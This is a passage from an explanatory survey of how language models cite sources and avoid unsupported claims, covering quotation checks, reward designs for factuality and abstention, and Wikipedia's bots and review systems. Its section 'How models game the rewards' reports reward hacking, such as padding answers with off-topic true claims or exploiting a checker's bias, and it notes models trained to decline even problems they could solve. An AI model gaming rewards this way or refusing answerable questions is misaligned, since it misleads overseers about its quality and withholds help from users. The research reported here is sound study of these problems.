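Choosing whole documents first is evidently not enough. Command R+ predicts which documents it should cite before it writes, yet phrases that Wallat and colleagues planted in documents still led it to cite those documents. Selecting individual sentences and hiding everything else would be stricter, but evidence-first methods need several model calls and take a long time, according to *Citation Failure* (2025).

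### Exact quotations

Another design requires the model to copy the supporting words from the source. Software can then compare the quotation with the source character by character (string matching). This catches invented quotations, takes little computation and doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this design on 14 models with 222 synthetic clinical questions. The models received the same sections of four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and had to follow each claim with a short exact quotation. The software allowed small formatting differences and ellipses in the quotations. A language model then judged whether the quotations alone supported every part of the claim.

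| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | The same, when the prompt asked for support for every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |

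In most failures, the model added a detail that was missing from its quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should receive counselling about taking low-dose aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation, but its quotation recommended the counselling without mentioning 12 weeks. Less often, a model strengthened a recommendation or extended it to more patients. Quotations very rarely contradicted the claim.

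The last column shows that the original request for a short quotation caused part of the problem. Claude Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, but it scored lower even on sentences of similar length. The exact percentages depend on the judge. When Grok 4.3 replaced DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge, the share of GPT-5.4's quoted claims rated fully supported fell from 76.9% to 64.1%.

DeepSeek searched the guideline sections that each model had received and found passages for most of the unsupported details. Counting those passages would raise Claude Opus 5's total from 37.1% to 85.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that many claims are grounded in those sections, but a model that had learned the guidelines in training would produce the same result. Their prompt also told the models to write each claim before adding the quotation, so even an exact and sufficient quotation may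 not be what the claim was based on. Changing a dose in the guideline and asking again would help show whether a model used the section or relied on its training.

An exact quotation can also mislead. Suppose Marsh had written, "Local people say the lamp was first lit in 1911, but the harbour log gives 1913." A model could quote "the lamp was first lit in 1911", and the quotation would pass the string match. Zhang and colleagues' judge could not have caught the missing context either, because it was given only the question, the claim and the quotations.

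### Tracing an answer to training documents

If an answer came from the model's parameters, the relevant source is in the training data. Few researchers have tried to trace answers back to it. Schreieder and colleagues found only 25 approaches that attribute text to what a model learned in training, and most of those papers tested what existing models could do unaided.

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds long stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. It works for the institute's OLMo models because their training data is public, unlike that of most leading models.

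A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned the claim from that document. The model may have learned the date from many other pages that worded it differently, and a common phrase can match by coincidence. The lack of a match doesn't prove that the model made the claim up either, since a model can paraphrase. Testing a document's influence directly would mean retraining the model without it, which is usually too expensive. A match can still help an auditor. If it turns up the hotel's web page with the wrong date, the auditor knows that the error was in the training data and can search for other copies.

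## Training models to cite sources and to withhold unsupported claims

Developers can train a model to cite its sources and to leave out claims it can't support, instead of only asking for this in a prompt. In 45% of the papers that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, researchers trained a model, mostly by having it imitate examples. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and learns from the ones that score well, was less common when they searched the literature in February 2025.

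### Demonstrations and human preferences

For WebGPT (2021), OpenAI had people answer questions using a text-only web browser and collect passages as references, then trained a model to imitate them. It then asked people to compare pairs of answers and trained a reward model to predict which they would prefer, which made scoring new answers much faster. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) also learned from human judgements, but it backed its answers with exact quotations and could decline a question when its best attempt scored poorly.

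Training a model to imitate correct answers can teach it to guess. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B this way on factual questions. Every example included an answer, and the model stopped declining questions altogether. Across four sets of questions, its share of wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, and its share of correct answers fell.

### Scoring citations

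In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and a checker gives each one a score, called a reward. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and the rest less likely. A separate penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Nobody has to write an ideal answer, but if the checker mistakenly gives bad answers high scores, the model learns to produce more like them.

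Rewarding correct final answers doesn't seem to be enough to improve citations. Khan and Bhuyan's three search agents, which developers had trained this way, cited no more faithfully than the model they started from. Some newer rewards therefore score the citations too. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training a research agent, splits a report into claims and scores three things:

- Recall: the cited passages support the claim fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0).
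- Precision: the passages are relevant to the claim (1) or not (0).
- Format: the share of citations that point to a passage in the agent's own store.

If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one, much as Redi and colleagues' editors did. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses a similar reward and gives the weights:

reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × format score

F1 combines precision and recall for each claim: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

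Suppose an agent makes two claims about the fictional Harrow Point lighthouse, and a judge scores them by *DR Tulu*'s definitions. The first claim is that the keeper lit the electric lamp in 1913, and Marsh's book fully supports it. The second is that sailors could see the lamp from twenty miles away and that wrecks fell by half, but the cited newspaper gives only the distance.

| Claim | Recall | Precision | F1 |
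|---|---|---|---|
| The keeper lit the lamp in 1913 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twenty miles, and half the wrecks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

The average F1 is 0.83 and both citations are valid, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.90. The answer would get 1.0 without the words about wrecks, so training favours leaving them out.

The precision score should discourage the agent from citing everything it has read. But *DR Tulu*'s judge reads all of a claim's passages together, so an agent could probably add a useless citation next to a good one without losing points. This loophole is inferred from the formula rather than measured. Gao and colleagues' rule would catch the useless citation because it tests whether each citation contributes.

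Other researchers restrict when citations can earn points. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) grades a search agent's work against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and counts the rubric score only if the final answer is right. This keeps the agent focused on the answer, because a well-sourced wrong answer earns nothing. But an honest report with a wrong conclusion then earns no more than a fabricated one.

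*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the paper that a published passage cited. The model can choose only papers it has retrieved through Semantic Scholar, a scholarly index, so the design prevents most invented references even before training. The reward depends on naming the paper the original author cited, even if another paper supports the passage equally well.

None of these rewards tests whether the model used the source, so a post-rationalized citation can earn as much as a faithful one.

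### Scoring the facts

A checker can also score the claims themselves, even if the model cites nothing. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer from its parameters, and used web searches only to check the answers. Their reward is:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

T is the number of checkable claims in the answer, and F is the number that the search results support. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on general quality. The main model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1.

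If an answer makes four claims, three of them supported, and the judge prefers it, the reward is 3/5 + 0.1, or 0.70. Deleting the unsupported claim raises the reward to 3/4 + 0.1, or 0.85. Cutting the answer down to one correct claim lowers the reward to 0.60 at best. The "+ 1" in the denominator avoids dividing by zero, but it also gives longer accurate answers a small advantage.

Across six sets of questions, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, which still left almost a third unsupported. The average answer had 29.0 supported claims, up from 23.5, and 10.8 unsupported ones, down from 22.1. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the trained model's answers better 54.4% of the time, so training did not obviously make the answers less detailed or helpful.

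Slow checking is a practical obstacle because training requires scores for a huge number of answers. The original version of the checker, VeriScore, took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running many steps at once. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids live searches by using a checklist of facts and a model that estimates whether claims are true.

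Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. The whole answer gets 1 if a checker finds no contradiction with retrieved web pages, and 0 if it finds any. After this training, the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). Its average score on ten tests of other abilities went from 61.6 to 62.2.

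The main drawback was that the model often refused to answer. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined 55.2% of the time when it had the option. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When it had to answer every question, it did as well as before, so it had not forgotten the facts.

This reward puts the burden of proof on the checker, whereas Wikipedia puts it on the writer. A fabricated date for the Harrow Point lamp would earn full marks if none of the retrieved pages mentioned the lighthouse. The model doesn't seem to have relied on this loophole, because it also improved on the tests of long answers, which required support for each claim. But the researchers discarded training questions with fewer than three retrieved pages, so the training probably included few of the obscure subjects about which models make up the most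 claims.

### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

A model can also avoid fabricating a claim by declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that models guess instead partly because of how developers grade them.

The argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but birthdays follow no such patterns. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument in *Nature*, derives a minimum error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

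Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and declining has none. Developers who choose between models by accuracy will therefore tend to choose ones that guess.

OpenAI's SimpleQA results show that ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that makes almost three times as many errors. GPT-5 thinking mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%.

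The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score:

p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). The table shows the threshold for several penalties, the expected score for a model that is 60% sure of the 1913 date, and how the two OpenAI models would have scored per 100 questions.

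| Penalty L | Answering pays above | Expected score at 60% | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −212 | −651 |

The two models' ranking reverses if each wrong answer loses a point. Even GPT-5 thinking mini guessed too often by this standard, since declining every question would have earned a higher score of 0, though its instructions did not mention a penalty.

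The *Nature* version also tests how grading affects whether reducing errors looks worthwhile. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered SimpleQA questions twice and declined when their two answers disagreed. This method reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. But when each error was penalized one point, the method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

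The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much benchmarks influence developers. OpenAI itself released GPT-5 thinking mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini.

### Training models to decline

Wei and colleagues tested how the incentive affects a model by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of two rewards. Both gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first also gave −1 for "I don't know", so it treated abstaining as a wrong answer, as an accuracy-only benchmark does. The second gave 0 for "I don't know". The figures are averages over four sets of questions.

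| Training | Wrong | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without retrieved passages* | | | |
| None | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% |
| Declining scores −1 | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Declining scores 0 | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% |
| *With retrieved passages* | | | |
| None | 54.1% | 37.7% | 8.2% |
| Declining scores −1 | 47.7% | 52.2% | 0.1% |
| Declining scores 0 | 18.8% | 44.4% | 36.8% |

This is good evidence that the score for declining matters. When the model was given retrieved passages, the reward that tolerated declining led to about 29 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the other reward, but about 8 fewer right ones.

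Training a model on examples of refusals worked less well. Wei and colleagues trained a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it had gotten wrong in all of 256 attempts. Without retrieved passages, this reduced Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%, but its right answers also fell from 22.7% to 9.8%. With the reward that didn't penalize declining, the model answered 12.9% of questions incorrectly and 18.6% correctly.

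A harsher penalty for wrong answers makes a model more cautious. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, 11.4% of its answers were wrong. A penalty of 1 reduced this to 6.25%, and 87.6% were still right. A penalty of 10 reduced it to 2.75%, but the model declined 34.4% of the problems, including many it could have solved. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 declined every puzzle.

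Most of these errors are faulty reasoning rather than fabricated facts, but Mohamadi and colleagues found the same trade-off on medical questions. The right penalty depends on how the answer will be used. A student checking a date may want the model's best guess, while an editor adding the date to an encyclopedia may prefer no answer to a wrong one.

### Telling a model the penalty

OpenAI's researchers propose that benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. In the *Nature* experiment, the four models declined more often as the penalty rose. But without the double-answer method, they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

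Mohamadi and colleagues found that models responded even less to penalties. They told 11 frontier models about penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers to mathematics, medical and science questions. The models typically declined to answer fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference, since an unfamiliar name may be easier for a model to recognise than a mistake in its own calculation.

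When models decline to answer more often, they may be reacting to the prompt's wording. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 points.

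Poor confidence estimates can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon gave the models a candidate answer and the probability that it was right, and the threshold still barely affected their responses. Readers of a benchmark that reports only how often a model declines could therefore mistake a reaction to the instructions for good judgement.

These replies don't refute the argument about accuracy-only grading, but they weaken the case for fixing the problem through the prompt alone. Training on the stated penalty may not be enough either. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on prompts with different penalties, it responded in the right direction but weakly, and did worse than models trained for a single penalty. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

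Software can instead estimate the model's confidence in each answer and withhold those that fall below the threshold. Moon found that this worked better than the "I abstain" instruction at a 50% threshold when he tuned the estimates on the same questions he used for testing. It did worse than the instruction at a 75% threshold when he tuned the estimates on one set of questions and applied them to another.

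### How models game the rewards

A model can raise its score without becoming more useful by adding true claims that are off topic. In one of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' early experiments, a model that knew little about Leon Wildes described him as an immigration attorney and then listed many facts about immigration law, nearly all of them correct.

The same researchers measured this problem by training models with different parts of their reward.

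| Parts of the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Judge preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model that scored best on accuracy wrote the answers that the judge preferred least, because it added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Including the judge's preference in the reward largely fixed this, but the problem returned when the reward gave detail a high weight.

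Chen, Asai and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewarded Qwen3-8B using VeriScore. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, and it tended to write broad, obviously true statements. They don't mention a relevance term in this reward, so the comparison doesn't show that their all-or-nothing reward is better than Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' full formula.

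A model can also exploit the all-or-nothing reward by writing very short answers, which contain little that a web page could contradict. The model wrote brief, uninformative answers when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak. Tripling that penalty prevented this.

Models also learn to write answers that a particular checker rates highly. When Chen, Asai and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a factuality rating from 0 to 10, using the same checking model, the trained model exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles of answer. Training with a reward for general quality did worse on accuracy, and the share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the general quality score by only 0.1 points out of 10.

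Rewards for citations can have the same problem if they measure a citation's form instead of whether it supports the claim. In Zhang and colleagues' test, almost all of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the source, but they fully supported only a minority of its claims. A reward that only checked whether quotations matched would have penalized almost none of its answers.

Evaluating a trained model with the same checker used to train it can hide this kind of gaming. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced the risk by using different language models for training and for the final evaluation. But both versions of VeriScore split answers into claims and searched the web in much the same way, so they could miss the same errors. The researchers did not have people check the answers, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

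## Wikipedia's patrollers, bots and review before publication

Developers can run a checker over a model's answers before any user sees them, whereas Wikipedia does most of its checking after an edit is public. Suppose two people edit the article on the fictional Harrow Point lighthouse. The first replaces the opening paragraph with an obscenity. The second changes the year the keeper first lit the electric lamp from 1913 to 1911 and leaves in place the footnote citing page 88 of Marsh's book. Anyone can spot the obscenity at a glance, but catching the wrong year requires a copy of that page.

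### Edit filters and ClueBot NG

Edit filters check edits before the software saves them, using simple rules about unwanted contributions. Tran, Take and colleagues (2024) explain in *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* that filters can block an edit, warn the editor or tag the edit for review. When a filter blocks an edit, the editor sees a message and can report the block as a mistake, according to *Wichtige Fragen*, a researcher's working notes on the filters. A filter may well stop an obscenity, but it will miss a false date because simple rules can't determine which year is right.

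On English Wikipedia, the next check is ClueBot NG, a bot that has been reverting vandalism since 2010. It uses a neural network to score each edit and reverts those above a threshold. Its operators set the threshold by choosing the maximum share of good edits they are willing to revert by mistake. During the bot's trial, recorded in *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), this limit was 0.25%, which a developer called acceptable in exchange for removing more than half of all vandalism. The operators have also reported results for a stricter limit and a looser one. The table applies all three to an invented mix of 10,000 good edits and 1,000 acts of vandalism.

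| Limit on good edits reverted | Vandalism caught, according to the operators | Good edits lost | Vandalism left for people to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 100 | 450 |
| 0.25% | More than 50% | 25 | Fewer than 500 |
| 0.1% | 40% | 10 | 600 |

Going from the loosest limit to the strictest saves 90 good edits and lets through 150 more bad ones. The operators chose a limit of 0.1%, which is sensible if patrollers remove the remaining vandalism, because a person may never come back after a bot reverts their good edit.

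The limit applies to the share of good edits that the bot reverts, so mistakes make up a larger share of its reverts. With the invented mix, mistakes would be about 2% of reverts at the strictest limit and 15% at the loosest. In practice, other editors undid about 16% of the bot's reverts early on and about 8% by June 2023, according to *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?* (Samwalton9-WMF, 2023), a query on the Wikimedia Foundation's task tracker. Some of those reverts were probably correct, since a vandal can also undo a revert. The bot's maintainer replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had retrained the model since its approval, so retraining is unlikely to explain the drop.

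The bot also reverts far fewer edits than it used to. It made 1,500 to 2,500 reverts a day from 2010 to early 2013, but only 150 to 200 between September 2022 and June 2023. Samwalton9-WMF suggested that people might be making better edits, or that filters and locked pages might be stopping more of the bad ones. The maintainer suspected that the bot had been short of computing power since a server move in 2022. The discussion did not settle which explanation was right.

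ClueBot NG would probably remove the obscenity if the filters had missed it, but it would probably leave the date alone, since changing one digit looks like thousands of legitimate corrections. Earlier research that Mindel and colleagues summarise also found that bots miss minor forms of vandalism.

### What bots speed up

ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used the outages as natural experiments. While the bot was down, bad edits took almost twice as long to be reverted on average, and a smaller share of edits was reverted. But people and other tools eventually removed the bad edits that the bot would have caught.

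This is fairly strong evidence that the bot got damage reverted faster, because a software failure is unlikely to coincide with a change in how people edit. Speed matters because every extra hour exposes more readers to the damage. An outage would probably have less effect now, since the bot made about ten times as many reverts a day in 2011 as in early 2023.

Mindel and colleagues seem to contradict this result. They studied 4,473 quality problems in Wikipedia articles and measured how long editors took to resolve each one after someone detected it. The number of bots that edited the article during that time had no effect on how long cleanup took. Cleanup was faster when more people contributed, whether or not they had edited the article before. Cleanup took longer when editors cited policies to justify their changes.

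Both results can be right because vandalism and lasting quality problems require different work. A program only has to recognise the obscenity and restore the previous version. But suppose an editor has marked the lighthouse article as one-sided because it relies on the harbour board's own account. Restoring an earlier version would not fix this, so someone has to find other sources, read them and rewrite the text. Bots that fix links or dates may edit the article many times without making it less one-sided.

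The two studies also measure time from different starting points. Geiger and Halfaker measured from the bad edit, so their figure includes the time taken to notice it. Mindel and colleagues measured only from when someone had noticed the problem, so their figure leaves out any help bots give in finding problems.

The study's findings on people are correlations. Editors probably cite policies most often in disputes that were going to take a long time anyway, so the result doesn't show that citing policies slows anyone down. Articles that attract many contributors may also have easier problems or better sources. In the study, extra contributors helped less when fewer bots were editing the article, especially if the contributors were new to it. Bots may therefore help indirectly, perhaps by handling chores that newcomers overlook.

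### Coloured flags for patrollers

Patrollers see the new lighthouse date on Recent Changes, a running list of the latest edits, and editors who follow the article see it on their watchlists. Nobody can examine every edit closely, so patrollers look for signs of trouble, such as an editor without an account or a profile page. Some use Huggle, a program that ranks edits by how likely they are to be vandalism.

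Another tool, RCFilters, puts coloured dots next to suspicious edits on Recent Changes and on watchlists. The colours come from ORES, a machine learning system that estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange means "likely damaging" and red means "very likely damaging". *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied how these flags affected patrollers on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020.

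They compared edits scoring just above a threshold with edits scoring just below it. The two groups should be almost equally bad, so a jump in reverts at the threshold is probably due to the flag. The table gives their estimates of the share of edits reverted within 48 hours, without and with the flag. The figures for all editors are for English Wikipedia.

| Flag | All editors | Unregistered | Registered |
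|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 6% → 17% | 13.5% → 19.2% | 4.6% → 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | 25% → 47% | 33.5% → 50.2% | 15.5% → 44.5% |
| Very likely damaging | 73% → 80% | – | – |

The flags evidently have a large effect on what patrollers do. At the lowest threshold, about 11 in every 100 unflagged edits stayed up but would have been reverted if flagged. Many of these may be bad edits that patrollers missed, but some may be good edits that patrollers would have reverted because they trusted the flag.

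TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third person undid a revert, which should have become more common if flags led patrollers to remove good edits. Among reverts of unregistered editors, the rate fell slightly at the two higher thresholds, from 3.1% to 2.8% and from 3.3% to 2.9%, and showed no clear change at the lowest. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a bad revert is counted only if a third person notices and undoes it.

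The flags also narrowed a gap in how patrollers treated registered and unregistered editors. Without a flag, patrollers were two to three times as likely to revert an unregistered editor's edit as a registered editor's edit with a similar score. With a flag, the gap was much smaller, mainly because patrollers reverted more edits by registered editors. But at the lowest threshold, flagging raised the revert rate more for registered editors without a profile page (from 5.6% to 18.1%) than for those with one (from 4% to 7.4%). Flags therefore don't reliably protect newcomers from extra suspicion. ORES itself is also biased against unregistered editors.

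The method measures the effect of a flag only for edits that score near a threshold. It can't show whether Wikipedia as a whole became more accurate after the tool arrived, and the researchers' before-and-after comparisons failed because revert rates vary so much over time. It also provides little evidence about the lighthouse edit, which would probably score too low to be flagged.

### False facts planted as a test

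Researchers have tested how Wikipedia handles plausible errors by adding some themselves. Alexander Halavais, a professor, inserted subtle falsehoods, including a claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years. He expected them to last some time, but volunteers removed them all within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006).

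That result may exaggerate how well editors spot false statements. Patrollers who catch one bad edit often check the same person's other edits, so one obvious mistake can lead them to the rest. The philosopher P. D. Magnus tried to make this harder when he planted false claims in articles about philosophers in November and December 2007. The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on wikipedia* (2008) reports that editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours. The median response took 2 hours 15 minutes.

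In *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, Magnus lists what happened to each of the 36 claims. Editors removed 15 and marked three as needing a citation, and the other 18 are listed as not fixed. Editors took two minutes to remove a claim that Søren Kierkegaard had been mauled by a wild dog. They left in place claims that Bertrand Russell had published poetry under a pseudonym and that Karl Popper had recommended milking cows as preparation for philosophy.

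Even in this test, some removals came from checking a contributor's other edits. One patroller undid three claims in the order in which Magnus had entered them, and another user undid a different run of three. If each user noticed only the first claim and found the other two this way, four of the 15 removals don't show how easy those sentences were to spot. Chance also played a part. The claim that David Hume had wrestled with local sportsmen lasted more than two days, until a vandal added sexual nonsense to the same article. The editor who removed the vandalism noticed the wrestling claim two minutes later and asked for a citation.

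Editors also had an easy reason to object, because the sentences Magnus lists have no sources. One editor removed a claim about Michel Foucault's paintings after three minutes and sent a standard warning about adding content without a reliable source. The lighthouse edit would be harder to catch, because the false date still has a footnote to a real book.

Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the study and found "surprisingly similar results". Both tests were small and covered only the early response. But they give no sign that 15 years of new tools, mostly designed to catch obvious damage, had made much difference to this kind of error.

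### Hoax articles

Hoax articles, whole pages about people or events that never existed, are easier to study because editors label and delete them. In the 2016 paper *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec examined all 21,218 articles on English Wikipedia that editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted after discussion.

Patrollers either approve a new article or mark it as suspicious. They reviewed 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day. Kumar and colleagues measured how long each hoax survived after that review before somebody flagged it. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of the review, 92% within a day and 96% within a month, but about 1% lasted more than a year.

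Hoaxes that survived their first day were much harder to remove, with a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. Such hoaxes are likely to be better made than average. They have also passed the only review Wikipedia arranges, so after that they are found only if a reader or editor becomes suspicious.

Most hoaxes that lasted at least a week had few readers. The typical one had three views a day, but 1% had 100 or more. Some did damage. A nonfiction book listed "Jar'Edo Wens", an invented Aboriginal god, as real before editors discovered the hoax in March 2015. The "Bicholim conflict", an invented war, held Wikipedia's "good article" rating for about five years.

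Good formatting helps a hoax survive. Kumar and colleagues showed participants pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. Participants were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A program was right 86% of the time on the same pairs.

Unlike the people, the program could use the editing history of the article's creator and count how often other articles had mentioned the subject beforehand. Hoaxes often come from accounts registered for the purpose, and most real subjects come up elsewhere on Wikipedia before they have their own article. The experiment therefore shows how little a page's appearance reveals. Patrollers who search for a source should do better than 66%.

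These survival figures cover only hoaxes that editors eventually caught. Undiscovered hoaxes are not in the data, so the true share that lasts more than a year must be higher than 1%, by an unknown amount. When Kumar and colleagues ran their program on Wikipedia's revision history, it found hoaxes that editors had missed.

The study also excludes false statements in real articles, such as the accusation against Seigenthaler or the wrong lighthouse date. Wikipedia has no label for a single false fact in an otherwise correct article, so researchers can't collect these errors in the same way. Semnani and colleagues' search for contradictions gives some idea of how many remain. Their estimate of 3.3% amounts to at least 80 million inconsistent facts, according to *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025).

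### Flagged Revisions

Some editions hold back certain edits until someone has reviewed them. Flagged Revisions, which German Wikipedia adopted in 2008, publishes trusted users' edits at once and puts everyone else's in a queue. Readers normally see the last approved version until a reviewer accepts, changes or rejects the new one. On German Wikipedia, people without an account can't become trusted users, while account holders do so automatically after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with a comment.

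Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, compared the 12 months before 17 Wikipedia editions introduced the system with the 12 months after. They counted edits that the public could see before someone reverted them. The monthly number fell by 1.8 standard deviations for unregistered editors, a very large drop compared with its usual variation, and by 1.3 for all editors together.

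This result is partly built into the design, since an edit that a reviewer rejects in the queue never becomes visible. It is more informative to ask whether people made better edits when they knew someone would review them. Tran and colleagues found no clear change in the share of edits that others reverted. They found some evidence that unregistered editors contributed less, but none that people making their first edit with an account did. The study could easily have missed moderate effects because the editions varied so much.

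Unregistered editors waited a median of two hours for review on German Wikipedia, which had nearly 20,000 reviewers, and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia, which had about 2,400. Holding edits for review on Russian Wikipedia keeps obscenities from readers, but it can also delay corrections by two weeks.

Review before publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the facts. One German user complained that the only guidance was to look for obvious vandalism, and a Polish moderator said some reviewers applied much stricter standards than others. A reviewer who follows the German guidance would probably approve the change to 1911. The software shows readers whether someone has reviewed the latest version, so the approval could make the false date look more trustworthy.

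### Why English Wikipedia scaled it back

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's founder, wanted every edition to use Flagged Revisions, and German users voted 905 to 362 to keep it after a trial year. But in 2009 the English community decided it did not have enough editors to review changes to all its articles. It settled on a version called Pending Changes, which covers only pages that attract heavy vandalism, and spent the next eight years debating and adjusting it.

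A 2024 study by Tran and colleagues, based on archived discussions and seven interviews, found that workload was only one of the objections to Flagged Revisions. The system gave a class of reviewers power over other people's edits, on a site where almost anyone had been able to edit or revert on equal terms. Some users feared that reviewers would use this power to protect their preferred content. Others worried about losing instant publication, one of the few rewards volunteers get. An interviewee from Farsi Wikipedia said people no longer felt excited about contributing.

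The software was also difficult to configure and maintain. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped introducing it on new editions in 2017, citing technical problems and the staff time it required. The system did what its designers intended, but it needs many reviewers and a community that accepts the hierarchy. German Wikipedia had more reviewers and wider acceptance than most editions.

### The effect on newcomers

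Checks that remove bad edits also remove some made by people who meant well. In a 2011 study, Halfaker and colleagues compared what editors did after 200,000 edits that were reverted and 200,000 that were not. According to Mindel and colleagues' summary of the study, reverts discouraged people from contributing, most of all when an experienced editor reverted a newcomer. Editors who stayed after a revert did better work and were less likely to be reverted again.

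A revert can therefore teach the rules or drive someone away. Explanations seem to matter, because earlier research cited by TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that newcomers were especially likely to leave when nobody clearly told them what they had done wrong. Another study by Halfaker and colleagues linked automated quality-control tools to the decline in active editors on English Wikipedia. People who make poor first edits may be less committed to begin with, which could explain part of the association.

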